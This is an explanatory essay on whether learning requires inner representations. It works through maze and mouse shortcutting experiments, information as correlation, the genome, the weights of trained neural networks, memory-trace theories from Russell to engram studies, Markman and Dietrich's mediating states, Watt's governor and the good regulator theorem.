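# Whether Learning Requires Inner Representations: Mediating States, the Genome and Trained Networks

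## Carrying information, representing, and having propositional content

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a mental representation as a part of a cognitive system that stands for something else, often something outside the system. Most cognitive scientists explain perception, memory and planning by positing such parts and asking what the system does with them. Critics reply that much intelligent behaviour doesn't require representations. People have long had a similar debate in biology, about whether the egg already contains the form of the organism or the form arises as the embryo grows, and whether DNA literally contains instructions. The debate has also spread to artificial neural networks, where researchers can read the numbers inside a network but don't agree on what, if anything, they represent.

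A rat explores a maze and learns where the food is. When someone blocks its usual route and opens several new ones, it takes the path that leads straight to the food. It has never run that path before, so it has never been rewarded for running it. This raises the question of what must be inside the rat for it to choose that path.

The psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues reported such a result in 1946. They trained rats on a winding route, blocked it, and offered 18 new paths that fanned out like the rays of a sun. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took the path that pointed at the food, 36 per cent where chance would give about 8. Tolman concluded that the rats had a "cognitive map", and the experiment went into the textbooks. It replicates badly. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 47 experiments with this kind of maze and found shortcutting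 above chance in only 17 per cent of them. In one close copy, which Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, describes, no rat at all took the shortcut, and more than a third took the paths next to the blocked one, as they would if they had simply learned to set off in that direction. (Duvelle and Grieves add that the wider case for cognitive maps rests on other evidence, which their count leaves alone. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, even argues that later readers have misread Tolman as a believer in inner representations.)

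Mice make a better example. Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, hid food in one of a hundred holes in a round arena, which the mice always entered by the same door. The mice first learned to find food at one site, A, and then at another, B. In the final test, with both sites empty, five of the eight mice ran to B and then to A, though A had held no food for four days and they had never been rewarded for going from B to A. Three of the five had gone from A to B while learning to find food at B, so the ground between the sites was not entirely new to them.

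These mice had no landmarks, so they relied on path integration, keeping track of their position from their own movements. This makes the word "map" open to doubt, because *Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* lists, among its conditions for a genuine novel route, that simple path integration should not explain it. But path integration alone gives the mouse only its present position relative to the door. To run from B to A, it also needs something retained from the training at A. Suppose, with invented figures, that A lies 70 cm ahead of the door and 30 cm to the left, while B lies 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. Subtracting B's position from A's gives a route from B to A of 30 cm ahead and 60 cm to the left. The mouse's internal state, whatever it is, yields roughly that result.

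It is tempting to go straight from here to the claim that the mouse has a belief about where the food is. The route to that conclusion has four steps, and each can fail separately:

1. Something inside the system persists between the experience and the later behaviour.
2. That something carries information.
3. A state that carries information and guides behaviour is a representation.
4. Whatever represents has propositional content, the kind of content that a whole sentence could state and that can be true or false.

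If all four hold, then every learned system contains states that are true or false in the way sentences are. A learned system here is any system whose present behaviour depends on changes that past experience or training made in it.

The steps are hard to test on mice and people because most of us already believe that animals with brains have something like thoughts, and that belief affects how we judge each premise. The genome is a clearer test case. It persists from one generation to the next, carries information in any ordinary statistical sense, and guides the building of a body. Yet it is far from obvious that a genome contains anything true or false. So either genomes do contain truths and falsehoods, which would be surprising, or one of the last two premises needs revising.

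### Information as correlation

The word "information" in the second premise has a thin, statistical sense. A state F carries correlational information about a state G when G is more probable given F than it is otherwise:

P(G|F) > P(G)

If F makes G less probable, then F carries information about the absence of G, by the same formula.

Tree rings are the stock example of carrying information. Suppose a forester counts the rings on 100 stumps. Forty stumps come from trees under fifty years old, and all forty have fewer than fifty rings. The other sixty come from older trees, but ten of these also have fewer than fifty rings because hard droughts kept them from laying down a ring in some years. So fifty stumps have a low count, and forty of those come from young trees. The probability that a given stump comes from a young tree is 0.4 before anyone counts its rings, and 40/50, or 0.8, given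 a low count. A low count doubles the probability, so it carries one bit of information on the usual logarithmic measure, since log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1.

Some philosophers have required more than a rise in probability. Fred Dretske's theory, the best-known early one, required P(G|F) = 1 and is discussed in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. By that standard, the low count in the forester's yard carries no information that the tree was young, because of the ten drought-stricken exceptions. This report uses the looser definition from here on. Because it is looser, the second premise is easy to satisfy, but the third is harder to defend.

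The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) compares correlational information with what biologists seem to mean when they speak of signals and codes, and the comparison shows how thin the correlational notion is. In the biologists' sense, a monkey's alarm call carries information about a snake, but the snake carries none about the call. Correlation, however, is symmetric. In the entry's tree example, every young tree has a low ring count, compared with half of all the trees. Being young therefore doubles the probability of a low count, and a low count doubles the probability of being young. Correlation is also nearly everywhere, in river pebbles and starlight as much as in brains.

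A stump's ring count also cannot be false, whereas an alarm call is false when there is no snake. If a forester concludes that one of the ten old trees with too few rings was young, the mistake is the forester's. That tree's stump has the same statistical relation to youth as the other forty-nine, and the figure of 0.8 already allows for such exceptions.

### What a representation adds

A representation stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Its vehicle is the physical thing, such as ink, a sound or a pattern of neural firing, and its content is what the vehicle stands for. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) calls mental representations "physical things with meaning" and uses "content" for the objects, properties and conditions they are about. A representation's accuracy condition is how things would have to be for it to be correct. Egan points out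 in *How to think about mental content* that people who dispute whether something is a representation may doubt that there is a suitable vehicle, or accept the vehicle but doubt that it has any content.

Tree rings do not meet this definition, at least for the tree. Foresters use the rings, but no mechanism in the tree responds to their number, and a drought that disrupts their growth does not cause them to misrepresent anything.

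In a drawn plan of the rat's maze, the vehicle is ink on paper and the content is a layout of walls with food in a certain place. If the plan shows the food in the wrong arm, it is wrong there but may be right everywhere else, so a map can be accurate in parts and by degrees. The sentence "The food is in the left arm", by contrast, has a single proposition as its content and is simply true or false. One can describe a map in a great many sentences, but people disagree about whether that gives the map itself propositional content.

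Suppose also that somebody chose the sentence by tossing a coin. Then it carries no correlational information about the food, because reading it does not change the probability that the food is in the left arm. The sentence is still about the food, and still false if the food is on the right. So carrying information about something is neither necessary for representing it, as the coin-toss sentence shows, nor sufficient, as the stump shows. Anyone who defends the third premise has to explain how a state that carries information comes to represent something by being used to guide behaviour.

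When Xu and colleagues moved the entrance around the arena, mice that had learned one food site ran to the spot where the food would have been if it had moved with the entrance, though food had never been there. Anyone who thinks the mouse represents the food's position will say that it misrepresented that position, but someone who prefers to speak only of causes and correlations can fully describe the same run without saying that the mouse got anything wrong.

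Two further distinctions matter for the fourth premise. First, some contents are smaller than a proposition. The content of the concept *dog* is dogs, and merely having the concept does not make a person right or wrong about anything. Second, propositional content differs from propositional format. The dispute over mental imagery was about format. One side held that the vehicles behind images are structured like sentences, and the other held that they are like pictures. A vehicle can have content that a sentence could state without being structured like a sentence, so the fact that nobody has found subjects and predicates written in the brain would be a poor objection to the fourth premise.

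### The genome and the trained network

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, a long molecule made of four kinds of chemical link, labelled A, C, G and T. To make a protein, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into a related molecule, RNA. A structure called the ribosome then moves along the copy three letters at a time, adding one amino acid to a chain for each triplet. The triplet CGT leads to the amino acid arginine, but if the first letter is changed to A, the cell adds serine instead. Because there are 64 triplets and only 20 amino acids, several triplets can lead to the same amino acid. A few triplets start or stop the chain. Other stretches of DNA affect when and where the cell makes its proteins.

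The genome indisputably carries correlational information. If all twenty amino acids were equally common, the chance of finding arginine at a given place in a protein would be one in twenty, but if the matching place in the gene has the triplet CGT, arginine is almost certain. Natural selection among an organism's ancestors plays the role that experience plays for the rat, and DNA links those past causes to the present body, although no individual organism learned this information.

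An artificial neural network is a large calculation made up of many small ones. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing negative totals with zero. The values that the units compute, called activations, are specific to one input, while the weights normally stay the same across inputs.

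Training sets a network's weights. Suppose a network has a single weight, 0.5, and multiplies its input by it. Given the input 2, it produces 1. If the right answer is 3, the error is 2, and the squared error is 4. The training procedure calculates how the squared error would change with a small change in the weight (here the slope is −8) and moves the weight a small way in the direction that reduces the error. With a step of one tenth of the slope, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.3, the output becomes 2.6, and the squared error falls to 0.16. A large language model gets its abilities from the same kind of step, repeated across billions of weights and a vast quantity of text. Its weights are the obvious counterpart of whatever lasted four days in the mouse, and its activations are more like what happens in the mouse during a single run.

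### Who rejects which premise

Hardly anybody denies that learning changes something in the body, but some researchers resist the first premise because they doubt that one can single out an inner state that produces the learned behaviour. They argue that behaviour may depend on a continuous interplay of brain, body and surroundings. Their favourite example is catching a ball. A fielder might calculate where the ball will land, but he could also reach the right place without this calculation, by running so that the ball seems to move at a constant speed. Markman and Dietrich, a psychologist and a philosopher, hold that all parties can accept the existence of "mediating states", which are internal states carrying information that the system uses in pursuing its goals. A reply, *Dynamical explanation and mental representations* (2001), addresses whether theorists who describe the mind as a dynamical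 system really do accept this.

The second premise has few opponents if "information" means correlation, because nobody seriously disputes that genes correlate with proteins. The philosopher of biology Sahotra Sarkar has called information in genetics a "metaphor that masquerades as a theoretical concept", but he is criticizing the richer notion of information, which involves codes and programs.

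Most of the dispute is over the third premise. Markman and Dietrich treat it as close to a definition, since they take the mediating state to capture the core idea of a representation and leave theories of content to others. Anthony Chemero accepts information but rejects mental representations. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin likewise oppose using contentful information to explain basic kinds of cognition. Defenders of teleosemantics, a much larger group in which Ruth Millikan is the leading figure, believe in representations but still think the premise is false as it stands. They hold that a state represents only if it has the right biological function, usually one that natural selection gave it. Developmental systems theorists raise a separate objection about the genome. They point out that temperature and nutrition also carry information about how an embryo will turn out, so if that were enough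 for representing, they would represent the organism as well as its DNA does.

Those who reject the fourth premise can accept all the others. They point to representations whose function is to bring something about. Ward (2026) calls such states directive and notes that neuroscientists regularly attribute non-descriptive contents, such as motor commands, to the brain. If the triplet CGT has any content, "add arginine next" is a more natural candidate than "arginine comes next". A cell can fail to carry out such an instruction, but the failure would not make the instruction false.

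## Whether learning must leave a mediating state inside the system

Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that learning must change something inside the learner. His doubt would apply even to a mouse that runs to the place where it found food four days ago, though finding the food must surely have changed something in the mouse. Klagge's *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality* quotes at length some remarks he dictated in late 1947 about a plant that grows from seed. In his example, the seed always produces the same kind of plant as the one it came from, but nothing in the seed corresponds to that plant, so the only way to tell what will grow is to find out where the seed came from. Wittgenstein saw no reason why thoughts could not arise in the same way. He recognises a man he saw years ago and remembers his name, and he asks, "Why must a trace have been left behind?" He adds that if this upsets our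 idea of causality, it is high time something did. He cut these remarks out of the typescript and kept them for later use, and they were published after his death in the collection *Zettel*.

The seed example has a mild and a strong reading. On the mild reading, a poppy seed and a mustard seed differ inside, but their differences don't match the differences between the plants, just as two telephone numbers differ without resembling the people who answer. On the strong reading, the seeds are physically identical and grow in identical soil, and one becomes a poppy only because its parent was a poppy. Only the strong reading conflicts with the first premise, that something inside persists between the experience and the later behaviour. Wittgenstein seems to have meant at least to allow for the strong reading, since he says an organism might come from something "quite amorphous, as it were causelessly".

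Real seeds aren't like this, because they contain DNA, but Wittgenstein only needed the case to be conceivable. He also imagines a critic who objects that nobody would talk this way about a machine, and he replies by asking who says an animal's body is a machine in this sense. Artificial neural networks are machines in this sense, so his reply gives no reason to doubt the first premise as applied to them. An engineer can copy a network's weights to a computer that took no part in the training, and the copy will behave like the original despite its different history.

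Bertrand Russell had proposed something similar, with more caution, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He was responding to the zoologist Richard Semon, who had coined the word "engram" for the lasting change that an experience makes in an organism. *Richard Semon's Theory of Memory* (1978) treats the word as roughly equivalent to "memory trace". Semon admitted that he could say little about engrams except that they were some kind of material change. Russell thought that science should do without them until somebody found one. *Russell on Mnemic Causation* (Bernecker, 2001) explains that Russell allowed a past experience to cause a present memory directly, with no chain of events joining the two. He called this "mnemic causation". In his example, the smell of peat smoke reminds someone of an earlier occasion when they smelt it. The present smoke and the earlier smoke are both causes of the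 memory, and Russell's laws would have the form "A, B and C in the past, together with X now, cause Y now".

Russell did not think this was likely to be the final truth. He leaned towards brain traces as a working hypothesis, but he pointed out that the evidence of his time did not prove them. Brain injuries destroy memories, which shows that memory requires a brain in suitable condition, but not that this condition is enough to produce the memory without help from the past event.

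### Whether the past can act directly

C. D. Broad objected in 1925 that last year's visit to a town no longer exists, so it cannot do anything now. Bernecker thinks this objection fails, because if a cause is simply whatever regularly comes before its effect, as Russell held, then causes don't have to "do" anything, and a cause may lie years before its effect. Bernecker adds that ordinary causes also come a short interval before their effects, so Broad's objection would count against traces too. This second reply is less convincing, because a falling stone passes through every moment between release and landing, and a physicist can describe the fall without a gap.

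David Hume had a better reason for wanting causes to be next to their effects. If there is a gap between them, something could happen in it to prevent the effect. A knock on the head does this to memories. According to the trace theory, the knock damaged the trace. According to Russell's theory, the knock left the past experience unchanged, so he needs another explanation of why it has lost its effect. He can say that remembering also requires a healthy brain. That works for a patient who has lost all his memories. But if a patient has lost only one memory, Russell needs a separate brain condition for that memory, and that condition would effectively be a trace.

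Rosen (1975), in *An Argument for the Logical Notion of a Memory Trace*, goes further and offers a deductive argument that traces exist. One of its assumptions is that causes and effects connect without gaps in space and time, which is the very thing Russell was questioning. It is still worth seeing how little one has to assume. Let x be the complete physical state of an animal at the start of a test, u everything that reaches it from outside during the test, and y what it does. Most of science takes it for granted that

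y = F(x, u)

so that the past affects behaviour only through the present state and the present surroundings. Now suppose that two mice with different training face the same u and behave differently. Then F(x₁, u) ≠ F(x₂, u), and so x₁ ≠ x₂. The mice must differ inside at the start of the test. (If chance plays a part, the same argument works for the probabilities of what they do.) Russell's alternative is y = F(x, u, h), where h is the animal's history.

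This supports the first premise for any system that obeys the equation, but it establishes almost nothing about what persists. The difference between the mice might be in their synapses, but the argument would also allow it to be in their leg muscles. The argument is much weaker than the theorems on which a competent agent must contain a model of its environment. It also depends on where the system ends. Ants that follow a scent trail behave differently because of what other ants did earlier, but the change is in the ground, so it belongs to u.

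The second premise, that the persisting state carries information, needs little further argument. Any internal state that training makes more likely carries correlational information about the training, just as a low ring count indicates that a tree is young.

How accurately a learned state reflects the present depends on how much the world has changed since training. When Xu and colleagues' mice ran to site A, whatever had lasted in them from training was a good guide to where food had been four days earlier but a poor guide to where it was now.

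### The memory trace

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher's "Remembering" (1966) made causal continuity part of the definition of memory. *Extended and Constructive Remembering* (Sutton and Windhorst, 2009) sets out the definition's three conditions. Someone remembers an event only if they represent it with reasonable accuracy, they experienced it, and the experience helped to produce a state, or a series of states, that finally helped to produce the representation.

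The last condition needs the most explanation, because the wrong sort of causal chain can also connect an experience with a later report. Suppose that Kent has a car accident and tells Gray about it. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, and Gray then tells him what happened. Kent can now describe the first accident partly because he was in it, but he knows about it from Gray and doesn't remember it.

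Martin and Deutscher use two examples to reject a rule that would exclude this case by requiring the causal chain to stay inside the person's body. In one, a student who can't remember the formulae in his chemistry book burns them into his palm with a hot needle. In the examination he feels the marks and writes the formulae down. The chain never leaves his body, but he doesn't remember what he read in the book. In the other, some creatures receive metal boxes from a factory at birth and can remember only while connected to them. They remember as we do, without consulting the boxes, although part of the chain runs outside their bodies.

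The student's palm satisfies the first two premises, since the scars persist, carry information about the formulae and guide his writing. Those premises therefore require less than memory in the ordinary sense. The boxes raise a problem about the word "inside" in the first premise, and Sutton and Windhorst argue that the same problem arises with real people. They quote an elderly couple trying to name a show from their honeymoon about fifty years earlier. Neither can name it at first, but the wife remembers that John Hanson was in it. The husband then says "Desert Song", and she recognises the title. Part of what the husband needed came from outside the learned system if that system is the husband, but from inside it if the system is the couple.

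Martin and Deutscher held that the trace must be a "structural analogue" of the experience. They compared it to the groove of a gramophone record, whose shape follows the shape of the sound. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, explain that this requirement was meant to exclude lasting effects of an event that are not memories of it. Suppose that a hypnotist at a magic show leaves Roger open to suggestion, and that a friend later describes the show to him while he is in this state and he accepts the description. His suggestibility began at the show, persisted and helped to produce his belief, but it is not a memory of the show. Martin and Deutscher therefore required a trace that represents the event and supplies the content of the recollection, which goes well beyond the first two premises. Michaelian and Robins drop the structural analogue because it commits the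 theory to a disputed account of how mental representation works. Deutscher kept it in a modest form in his encyclopedia entry *Memory* (2017), which reports the view that we remember an event only so far as we retain a structural analogue of some aspect of it.

Unlike the sounds in a record groove, memories need not each have their own stretch of material. Take a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Training teaches it to answer 3 to the input (1, 1) and 1 to the input (1, −1). The weights must then be 2 and 1, since 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. If further training changes the second answer to −1 and leaves the first alone, the weights become 1 and 2. Both weights have changed, but their sum, which stores the first answer, is still 3. Their difference, which stores the second answer, has gone from 1 to −1. The two memories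 are therefore distinct quantities stored in the same two weights. Anyone looking for a separate piece of the network that holds each memory would find none, and might wrongly conclude that no trace existed.

### Convenient summary or real thing

Psychologists had their own version of the dispute over traces. Suppose a researcher varies three things in a rat's training: the number of rewarded runs, the size of the reward and the time since the last run. She then measures how fast the rat runs, how often it chooses the right arm and how long it keeps trying when the food has gone. If she relates each cause to each measure, she has nine relations to establish. If she first combines the causes into one number, "habit strength", and predicts each measure from that, she has only six. She can also predict that two rats with equal habit strength will behave alike on all three measures, whatever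 their training.

In 1948 Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl separated two things that "habit strength" might mean. An intervening variable only summarises relations between things the researcher can observe, so it cannot be wrong if those relations hold. A hypothetical construct is something the theory takes to exist beyond those relations, such as a change in the rat's synapses, and it might not exist even if every prediction about the rat's running came true. Tolman had introduced the term "intervening variable" himself, so his "cognitive map" may have been closer to a summary of this kind than to a map inside the rat's head. That would fit Delmore's view that later readers have misunderstood Tolman.

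The first premise requires a hypothetical construct, because a variable that only summarises a psychologist's data can't persist inside an animal. This is a problem for Bernecker's defence of traces. He argues that the evidence from neurobiology leaves the choice between traces and mnemic causation open, and that we should accept traces as theoretical constructs because we need them to explain memory. But he then compares their status to that of the equator or a centre of gravity. A centre of gravity is useful for calculating how a body will move, but it can't be removed while the rest of the body is left unchanged. If traces are like that, they can't connect a past experience to a present memory.

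Bernecker's arguments are better than the comparison. One is that people who can recount an event keep this ability while they are asleep or thinking about something else, so something in them must continue too. (Russell would have replied that an unused ability is nothing actual, and that attributing it to someone only says what their past would cause if they were asked the right question.) Another argument is that encoding and retrieval involve different kinds of dependence. Suppose that Oscar is so depressed that he recalls every meeting as unpleasant. When he recalls a meeting that really was unpleasant, he is right by luck and doesn't remember it, because he would have recalled a pleasant one the same way. So encoding must be sensitive to what happened. Retrieval doesn't require the same kind of dependence, because someone whose memory works normally still remembers even if a friend's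 prompting would have produced the same words had the memory failed. Bernecker concludes that remembering requires separate stages of encoding, storage and retrieval, and therefore traces. At most, this shows that our concept of remembering has stages. A defender of Russell could put different conditions on the past event and the present prompt without positing anything between them.

Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, describes a more useful standard for deciding whether such things exist. On the usual realist view, we should believe in a theoretical posit if our best-supported theories can't explain what we observe without it. Drayson is writing about representations, but the standard also applies to traces, and it makes their existence an empirical question.

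### Looking for the trace in the brain

Some early evidence came from the surgeon Wilder Penfield, who operated on epileptic patients while they were awake. Bernecker describes how electrical stimulation of the temporal lobes gave some of them vivid memories. One patient heard her child and the noises of the neighbourhood, and another saw a bottling company. But only 40 of the 520 patients stimulated there reported such memories, and Penfield didn't test whether stimulating the same spot again brought back the same memory. Later work found that these flashbacks occurred only when the stimulation also activated the limbic structures, which play a part in emotion. So the results don't show that Penfield's electrode was touching a memory trace.

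Neuroscientists can now be much more selective about which cells they manipulate. Certain genes switch on when a neuron is active, and researchers use these genes to make the neurons that were active during learning produce a fluorescent or light-sensitive protein (O'Sullivan, 2025, *Engrams reconsidered*). They can later find those neurons and activate or silence them.

Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues published a well-known experiment of this kind in 2012. They gave mice electric shocks in one box and labelled the hippocampal cells that were active at the time. The label included a light-sensitive protein, which let the researchers activate the cells later. When they put the mice in a different box and shone light on the labelled cells through an optical fibre, the mice froze, as frightened mice do. Mice that had received no shocks didn't freeze, although a similar proportion of their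 cells carried the protein. Shocked mice whose label lacked the protein didn't freeze either. In a further test, the researchers labelled cells that were active in a harmless box and then shocked the mice in another. Activating the labelled cells did not make these mice freeze, although they had learned to fear the box where they were shocked.

This partly answers Russell's complaint that brain injuries only show what memory needs. The researchers produced the learned behaviour by activating particular cells, without the box that normally triggers it. Silencing or destroying such cells often prevents the behaviour, as O'Sullivan reports, whereas activating other cells doesn't produce it. A follower of Russell could still propose a law that connects the past shock directly with the same cells' present activity, even if nothing in the cells had changed. But we would need a strong reason to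 prefer such a law, because experience is known to alter the connections between neurons, and altered connections would explain the result without it.

The experiment doesn't show what the cells' activity means, if it means anything. The mice would freeze if the activity meant "I received a shock in that box", but they would also freeze if it meant only "danger", or if it was a command to freeze. They might even freeze through a chain of causes that had no content. O'Sullivan gives four criteria that neuroscientists use for an engram: learning produces a lasting change, the change can become active again, it lies dormant in between, and its content survives from encoding to retrieval. The labelling experiments are good evidence for the first two. The last criterion assumes there is content, and O'Sullivan argues that neuroscience still lacks a theory of what information engrams carry, if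 any.

### Markman and Dietrich's mediating states

Markman and Dietrich (2000), in *In Defense of Representation*, give four conditions for the mediating states that they hoped everyone could accept. A thermostat meets all four:

1. There is an entity with changing internal states, some of which are goal states. In a thermostat the curve of a metal strip changes, and the setting on the dial serves as the goal, although the thermostat does not know that it has one.
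2. There is an environment outside it that also changes. This is the room.
3. Information passes in both directions between the two. The strip bends as the room warms or cools, and the heater changes the temperature of the room.
4. Internal processes act on the internal states in ways that serve the entity's goals. When the strip bends far enough, a switch turns the heater on or off.

The last condition excludes many states, such as a sunburn, which carries information about how long someone spent in the sun but which the body doesn't use as a guide to anything. A thermostat does use its metal strip as a guide to the room's temperature, and that guide can be wrong. If somebody holds a lighted match under the strip in a freezing room, the heater stays off.

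A thermostat has a mediating state but doesn't learn, because its strip follows the present temperature and keeps no record of past temperatures. Whether learning requires mediating states is a separate question. Markman and Dietrich address it with *enduring*, the first of five properties that a mediating state may have or lack. They count a neural network's connection weights as enduring mediating states and its activations as transient ones, and say a network could not learn without enduring states.

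Markman and Dietrich draw a rather sharp line between enduring and transient states. One of their transient examples is a sea slug that withdraws its gill less and less if an experimenter keeps touching it. Each touch makes a neuron release less of its chemical transmitter, and the effect wears off when the touching stops. They say that the slug stores no past states and has only a current reflex strength. But that strength depends on how often something has touched the slug lately, so it carries information about the recent past. In this respect, the reflex strength differs from a network's weights mainly in how long it lasts.

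A mediating state may also be *discrete*, with separate parts that a process can pick out. Markman and Dietrich thought that some tasks require discrete states. They discuss a model that represented word meanings as points in a space of about 300 dimensions. It answered a synonym test by choosing nearby words, and did about as well as non-native speakers of English. They expected it to fail on antonyms, because "up" and "down" are close together and the model had no separate part for direction. Today's language models answer such questions easily, and their activations are also lists of continuous values, so the argument looks weaker than it did in 2000. The two-weight network also shows that a process can recover distinct facts from a state that has no separate part for each.

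States are *compositional* when they combine parts in definite roles, as people must somehow do to tell "The Giants beat the Jets" from "The Jets beat the Giants". They are *abstract* when they apply across many subjects. People seem to have fewer abstract states than a logician might expect. When people are shown cards marked A, 4, 7 and J and asked which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel has an odd number on the back, nearly everyone turns over the A, but few turn over the 4, even though a vowel on its back would break the rule. They do much better when the rule is a familiar social one, such as who has permission to do something.

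The last property is being *rule-governed*, and Markman and Dietrich warn against seeing rules wherever behaviour is regular. Young babies make stepping movements when held upright, then stop, then start again when they learn to walk. The weight of their legs, rather than a change in the rules they follow, may explain much of this pattern. Older babies step again when supported in water, and younger ones stop when researchers attach small weights to their legs. Grammar is a better candidate for real rules. Baseball commentators say that a batter "flied out", although the past tense of "fly" is "flew", because this verb comes from the noun "fly ball".

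A mediating state may have any of these properties or none. Because Markman and Dietrich leave its content open, they compare themselves to Mendel, who posited genes without knowing about DNA. The comparison fits the first premise, since Mendel's factors might have been only a convenient summary of the ratios in his peas, and biologists later found something physical that corresponded to them. It fits content less well, because Mendel didn't know what genes are made of, which is like not knowing a state's vehicle. Biologists now know what genes are made of, but they still disagree about whether genes represent anything.

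The account has two weak points that matter for trained networks. Markman and Dietrich connect mediating states with the world by saying that the simplest ones, such as the visual features that help someone recognise a dog, carry information perfectly. They say error comes in only at higher levels, as when someone in the dark detects the features correctly but mistakes a heap of clothes for a dog. But they define the information that features carry as the presence of the "environmental conditions, whatever those are", that activated them. The features therefore cannot be wrong about the environment, because any external cause of their activation counts as correct. Even so, the claim that they carry information perfectly has exceptions if random firing in the brain can also activate them.

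The other weak point is that they seem to contradict themselves about computer models. They say that the data structures of most AI systems are not mediating states, because these structures correspond to nothing outside the machine, but a few pages later they count the weights of neural networks as mediating states. These claims could both be true if only some networks have the right connections to the world. But a network that sorts a fixed file of photographs has no effect on the input it receives next, so it is doubtful whether it meets their third condition, even though its weights persist and carry information about its training.

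### The steam-engine governor

People who think cognition can do without representations often point to James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls drop, and the valve opens again.

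In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary governor that works like a computer. The imaginary one measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, and moves it. Watt's governor does the same job without any of these steps. Van Gelder described it with an equation for the angle θ between the arms and the spindle:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

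Here θ′ is how fast the angle is changing and θ″ is the acceleration of that change. The engine's speed is ω, the gearing n turns it into the speed of the spindle, g is the strength of gravity, l is the length of the arms and r allows for friction. The first term on the right swings the balls outwards, the second pulls them down, and the third slows their movement. When the arms are out and have settled at a steady angle, θ′ and θ″ are both zero, and the equation reduces to

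cos θ = g / l(nω)²

Arms half a metre long stay at about 38 degrees when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second, and at about 57 degrees when it turns at 6.

Van Gelder thought it was a mistake to say that the angle represents the speed, partly because the angle matches the speed only when the arms have settled. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms are still at 38 degrees, the angle for 5, for a moment. He also thought that "represents" was too crude a word for the relation between two quantities that continually affect each other.

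William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does stand in for the speed. The valve responds directly only to the angle, and it can control the engine's speed only because the angle varies with that speed. Anyone who didn't know this would not understand why the governor works. Someone who agrees with Bechtel can describe the lag in the arms as a brief misrepresentation of the speed. On the looser definition of information, the angle carries information despite the lag, since an angle of 38 degrees still makes a speed near 5 more likely than it would otherwise be. Bechtel seems right that the angle carries information and that the governor uses that information. Whether this is enough for the angle to represent the speed depends on what makes a mediating state a representation.

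The example is less relevant to learning than its popularity suggests, because the governor doesn't learn. It responds to the engine's speed just as it did when it was built. Suppose an engineer adds a screw that turns one notch whenever the engine runs dangerously fast, so that the valve closes a little sooner next time. The modified governor learns, in a small way, and what persists is the position of the screw. Van Gelder's kind of equation can describe this governor too, with the screw's position as one more variable. Such equations have the form y = F(x, u), where what the system does next (y) depends only on its present state (x) and its surroundings (u). A theorist who uses them to explain learning has therefore already accepted something very like the first premise.

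Markman and Dietrich claim much wider agreement than this, among virtually everyone in psychology and AI. Chemero replies in *Dynamical explanation and mental representations* that this is "simply false" of the dynamical theorists, many of whom are anti-representationalists. This alone doesn't refute Markman and Dietrich, who distinguish mediating states from representations so that anti-representationalists can accept the former. They compare mediating states to birds and representations to eagles, since someone who denies that there are eagles may still agree that there are birds.

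But they don't keep to the distinction. In a footnote they write of agreeing that there are "mediating states and hence representations", although representations are only one kind of mediating state. Chemero has good reason to resist that inference, since he can accept that something in the governor persists or varies and correlates with the engine's speed, while denying that it helps to call this a representation. The agreement on persisting states and correlations is real however Markman and Dietrich define their terms, but any agreement on representations depends on their definitions, because their four conditions don't mention standing for something correctly or incorrectly.

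## Theorems that say a competent agent must contain a model

Markman and Dietrich require only that a mediating state carry information and serve a goal. Other researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim that any agent good enough at its task must contain a model of its surroundings. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, hoped that such a proof would give the study of the brain a theoretical basis. They argued that a brain that regulates its owner's survival well must build models of its environment as it learns. More recent theorems make similar claims about AI agents, but they establish quite different things, largely because they define "model" differently.

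### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and the two together produce an outcome Z. The system's states occur with fixed probabilities, and the regulator has some probability of taking each action in each state. Its success depends on the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z)

Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. The best regulators are those that make it as small as possible. (This isn't quite success in the ordinary sense. A heater that kept every room at exactly 50 degrees would count as perfect.)

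The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators follows a mapping from S to R, with exactly one response to each state of the system. To prove this, suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes takes an action that leads to another. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would make the outcomes less scattered, so this regulator isn't one of the best. All the actions a best regulator might take in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Removing all but one of these actions for each state would leave a mapping without changing the outcomes.

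Suppose the system's state is 0, 1 or 2, the regulator also picks 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is their sum, with 3 counting as 0 and 4 as 1. A regulator that picks 0 for state 0, 2 for state 1 and 1 for state 2 always produces the outcome 0. It picks a different number for each state, so anyone who sees the number can work out the state. But suppose instead that the outcome depends only on what the regulator picks. A regulator that always picks 0 is then perfect. Its mapping from states to actions sends every state to 0, and this mapping is a model of the system in Conant and Ashby's sense, although the regulator's actions carry no information about the system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and concludes that the theorem gives no meaningful evidence of a model.

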